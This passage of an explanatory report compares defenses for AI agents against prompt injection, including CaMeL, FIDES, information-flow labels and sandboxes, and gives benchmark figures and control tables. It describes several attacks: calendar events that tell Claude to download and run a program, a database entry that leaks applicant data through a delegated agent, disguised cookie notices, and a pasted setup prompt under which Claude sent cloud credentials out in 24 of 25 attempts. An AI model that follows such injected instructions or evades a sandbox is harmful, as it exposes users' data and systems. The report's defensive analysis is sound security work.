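2. An interpreter, the ordinary software that carries out the program, calls the tools and stores their results in variables. The privileged model doesn't see the contents.
3. If the plan needs a detail from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for it in a fixed format, such as an email address.
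4. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), they record where the value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on the inputs and allows or denies the call.

In Bob's case, the address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. A policy for sending email could allow recipients the user already trusts and require her approval for any others.

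The labels need a rule for values that combine several sources. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give one for readers. If z combines x and y, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carla may read another. A summary of both may be shared only with Bob. Similarly, a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted.

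The strongest control for prompt injection applies this method, information-flow control, which is decades older than language models. Willison praises CaMeL for relying on established security engineering instead of more AI. Check Point is still right that the boundary is new, because ordinary harnesses mix all their text in one context without tracking where each part came from.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

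Researchers usually test such defenses on AgentDojo, whose 97 tasks cover banking, travel, office work and Slack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa et al., 2025) compares CaMeL with an undefended agent, both using GPT-4o. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a later run of CaMeL's released code.

| Measure | No defense | CaMeL, published figures | CaMeL, *SecureClaw*'s run |
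|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 83.0% | 53.6% | 29.9% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% | 31.0% |

According to the published figures, CaMeL's task completion rate is about 29 points lower than the undefended agent's when nobody is attacking. Under attack, CaMeL completes slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, which the attacks often disrupt. It also uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. The comparison is approximate because Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results and used the published ones.

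The lower figures in *SecureClaw* may be partly due to the software used to connect CaMeL to the test. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) states that CaMeL maintains "comparable task performance", but neither set of figures supports this.

Less restrictive designs complete more tasks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes flow control from policy control, which restricts tool use through rules written by a person or generated from the user's request. In *SecureClaw*'s test, Progent, a policy-control system, let 24 of 629 attacks through, and SecureClaw let four through. Both completed 60.8% of the tasks that contained no attack.

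CaMeL's result of zero successful attacks isn't remarkable by itself, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues also got zero with a filter that uses a model to remove suspicious instructions from tool results. Their agent completed 74.1% of tasks. They argue that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak to separate good defenses from poor ones. CaMeL's structure is a better argument for it. An attacker may get an instruction past a filter by rewording it, but rewording doesn't help against CaMeL because its planning model never reads the text.

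That protection covers only the sequence of steps. The policies have to protect the data, and somebody has to write and maintain them. Willison says this makes him nervous because he still struggles with permission rules after two decades in application security. If the policies often send decisions to the user, approval fatigue returns.

CaMeL also trusts the user's message, which may be a mistake. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code that looked like routine setup work but included a step that sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. A privileged model would have accepted that step as part of the user's request. Only a policy, a network limit or a sandbox that hid the credentials could have stopped the theft.

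Tool descriptions are another trusted input, which leaves these designs open to tool poisoning. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) proposes a form of isolated planning to defend against it. On AgentDojo, the method uses about 1.4 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

### Work that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo contains no programming tasks, which are harder to plan in advance. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final answer will complete it whatever the tools return. Sending a named file to a named person is data-independent, but fixing a failing test isn't, because the agent has to read the error before it can decide what to change.

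Microsoft's FIDES lets the planning model choose one step at a time. It stores untrusted results in variables, so the model can pass them to another tool without reading them. If the next step depends on what a result contains, the planning model can query a quarantined model, which must answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. If the planning model reads the raw text instead, FIDES marks the whole context as untrusted and blocks consequential actions from then on.

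With appropriate policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without them, practical attacks still worked, so hiding text in variables isn't enough. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1.

Even a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text gives the attacker some influence. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby and colleagues (2026) point out that these systems often relax their guarantees to remain usable, and say that reviewers must examine those exceptions.

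*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit a choice already in the plan. The paper's agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Its planner has to write every step in advance, including what to do if a cookie notice appears. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent follows the plan and clicks it. The researchers call this branch steering. A coding agent would face the same problem if its plan were to install any package named in an error message.

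The drawbacks of planning everything in advance also grow as tasks get longer. Plans for AgentDojo averaged about five tool calls, while plans for operating a computer averaged 41. The protected agent kept at most 57% of the performance of unrestricted frontier models.

*Twin Agent* (2026) applies the separation to programming by modifying an agent that fixes bugs reported on GitHub. One agent proposes a command that is never run, while another, the Safe Agent, can run commands. Both receive the output. The paper tests the design by adding instructions to bug reports, such as an order to write or delete a file. Attackers reached agents in build pipelines in a similar way, but a hostile repository could also put text in the output that both agents read.

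### When one agent instructs another

Coding agents increasingly delegate work to other agents, and protecting each one separately isn't enough. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent coordinated two others. All three used CaMeL, without policies on data. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack.

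The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator treated the instruction as untrusted data. The coordinator then put a summary containing it into a request to the messaging agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner added a step to send the email, and the data went to the attacker.

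The researchers also prove that in any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will carry that data into an agent's instructions. The proof assumes only that agents can pass on a tool's result in their requests, which is what makes delegation useful.

The proposed remedy splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so data derived from that output must go in the variables, which the receiving planner can't read. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection for each agent, and never with the two-part requests.

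GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any of this protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work. For the newest models, this test measures the defense's drawbacks better than its benefits.

That penalty is shrinking. On a separate set of professional tasks, protecting each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The two-part requests lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

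Anthropic warns of the same danger in its own products. A subagent can protect the main agent by reading untrusted content and returning only structured facts. But if the harness trusts the subagent's answer more than an ordinary tool result, an attacker gains a new route to the main agent.

### The calendar attack under four controls

In LayerX's calendar attack, an outsider's event contained instructions for Claude to download and run a program. The attack is a useful test because the user's request to "take care of" her events was so open-ended.

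Suppose Desktop Commander ran in a sandbox with access to one folder and a few approved addresses. The attacker's program would fail to download unless its site was approved, as a code-hosting site may well be on a developer's machine. In that case, the program would run and could damage the folder's contents, but it couldn't read login keys or change startup files outside the folder. The sandbox wouldn't restrict the calendar connector, so Claude could still copy private meetings into a new event, as Gemini did. The user could no longer have Claude tidy her other folders or install software for the whole computer.

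An approval prompt would show her the command before it ran, and she could stop the attack by refusing it. But she might approve it, because the command would look like ordinary technical work and she had just asked Claude to deal with her calendar. A typical prompt also wouldn't show that the command came from a stranger's event, which is the fact she most needs. Claude could still do any task, but it would have to wait for her approval, so it couldn't finish a list of chores while she was away.

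With a flow rule, the harness would label the event as untrusted and refuse any command that depended on it, however the attacker phrased the text. Preventing a leak through the calendar would require a separate rule about who may read private events. The flow rule would also block legitimate commands, such as when a colleague's event asks her to run the weekly report script. The harness could exempt events she created herself, if it could reliably identify them.

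The last option is to split the work between two agents. The first reads the calendar and has no other tools, while the second can run commands but never reads an event. The first agent returns only a fixed set of facts, such as start times and whether two meetings overlap. No sentence in an event could then become a command, although a false start time could still make the second agent move a real meeting.

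The split would block the user's request as she phrased it, because nobody can plan how to "take care of" events before reading them. The second agent would have to choose from a short list of actions, such as declining or rescheduling a meeting. That list would cover resolving conflicts in her schedule, which is what LayerX thinks she meant.

The flow rule and the split don't depend on the user paying attention or the model resisting injected instructions. A vendor could soften the flow rule by letting the user override it after seeing the command and the event's author. This would provide the informed consent LayerX asked for, and the extra prompt would appear only when outside text had led to a command.

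### Who can apply each control

The table matches the boundaries in the reported attacks with the most direct control for each.

| Boundary | Control | Old or specific to agents | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project settings reach the harness | Read nothing before the user trusts the folder; ask separately before starting programs | Old | Tool vendor; administrator, by forbidding some settings |
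| A stranger's text reaches the model | Training to resist injected instructions | Specific to agents | Model developer |
| Data from that text reaches a tool | Labels for origin and readers, with a check before the call | Old idea in a new place | Tool vendor; administrator, by setting policies |
| The model's output becomes a command | Sandbox for files and network | Old | Tool vendor; administrator, by requiring it; user, by turning it on |
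| The agent edits a file that starts programs | Protection for that file | Old | Tool vendor |
| The user approves an action | A prompt with the real destination and the source of the request | Destination old, source specific to agents | Tool vendor |
| One connector's data reaches another connector | No more than two of Meta's three properties | Specific to agents | Tool vendor; administrator, by limiting connectors; user, by separating sessions |
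| A stranger's issue starts a pipeline | No secrets in the job that reads it | Old | Administrator of the repository |
| A marketplace delivers code | Comparison with the reviewed version | Old | Tool vendor; administrator, by choosing marketplaces |
| One agent instructs another | Separate instructions and data | Specific to agents | Tool vendor |

Tool vendors can apply eight of the ten controls, while users can apply two. This weakens Anthropic's argument that users are responsible for the tools they combine and the actions they approve. A user can avoid a dangerous connector, but she can't add a flow rule to Claude Desktop or correct the file name in a prompt.

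Model developers can reduce how often the other controls are needed. Anthropic reports that in Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt, rising to 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic concludes that protection in the model will never be complete and shouldn't be the only defense.

### What administrators can enforce

Administrators can set some limits that neither a hostile repository nor a tired user can override. They can use managed settings and similar controls to restrict a project's MCP servers, desktop extensions and plugin marketplaces. In Claude Cowork, they can also limit which folders the agent may open. Anthropic recommends such fixed limits where a typical user lacks the expertise to judge a request, and gives the example of an office worker who has to approve a complicated shell command.

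These settings mostly allow or forbid a whole component, so they can't replace a flow rule. An administrator's decision to allow a local MCP server now matters more in Claude Cowork because Anthropic moved such servers out of the virtual machine that protects the rest of the computer. Anthropic says the servers were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, broke when it was updated and sometimes needed access to other programs on the computer.

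Remote servers avoid that problem, but their operators can change them after approval. An administrator can inspect a local server's code and keep a fixed version. Anthropic continually reviews the remote servers in its directory and advises customers to test any others with fake data first.

Isolation can also make monitoring harder for security staff. Companies often run software that checks each computer for signs of an attack, and this software can't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterward, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

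### Official guidance and what vendors have adopted

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre mainly emphasizes limits that don't depend on a model. In its guidance comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, David C relates his advice to an AI security standard from the European body ETSI. He endorses a principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends a calendar invitation can't run programs on the recipient's computer, so Claude shouldn't be able to do so while acting on the invitation.

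David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early ones may reveal him. Such logging is more useful for a company's private system than for a coding agent, which an attacker can install and practice on privately. He advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests it may be the wrong place for a language model.

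OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks for applications built on language models. The choice of control depends on what untrusted text can cause the application to do.

The Model Context Protocol's annotations, in which developers describe their tools, could help a harness enforce Meta's rule. Meta suggests that developers could also declare which of the rule's three properties a tool call involves, so the harness could allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. The harness would need to verify these declarations, as it would the existing annotations.

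So far, Anthropic has relied mainly on isolation. It says the sandbox in Claude Code reduced permission prompts by 84%, and Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside its virtual machine. Willison (2026), who often complains that vendors document their sandboxes poorly, welcomed the detail in Anthropic's account. Anthropic also identifies a weakness in Claude Code, which is that a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it. A persuasive injection or a careless approval can cause that process to let a command run outside the sandbox.

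Anthropic and OpenAI use a second model to review some actions, but neither company describes labels that track text from its source to a command. Auto mode uses part of the two-model design, because its classifier never reads tool results, but the model that plans the work still does.
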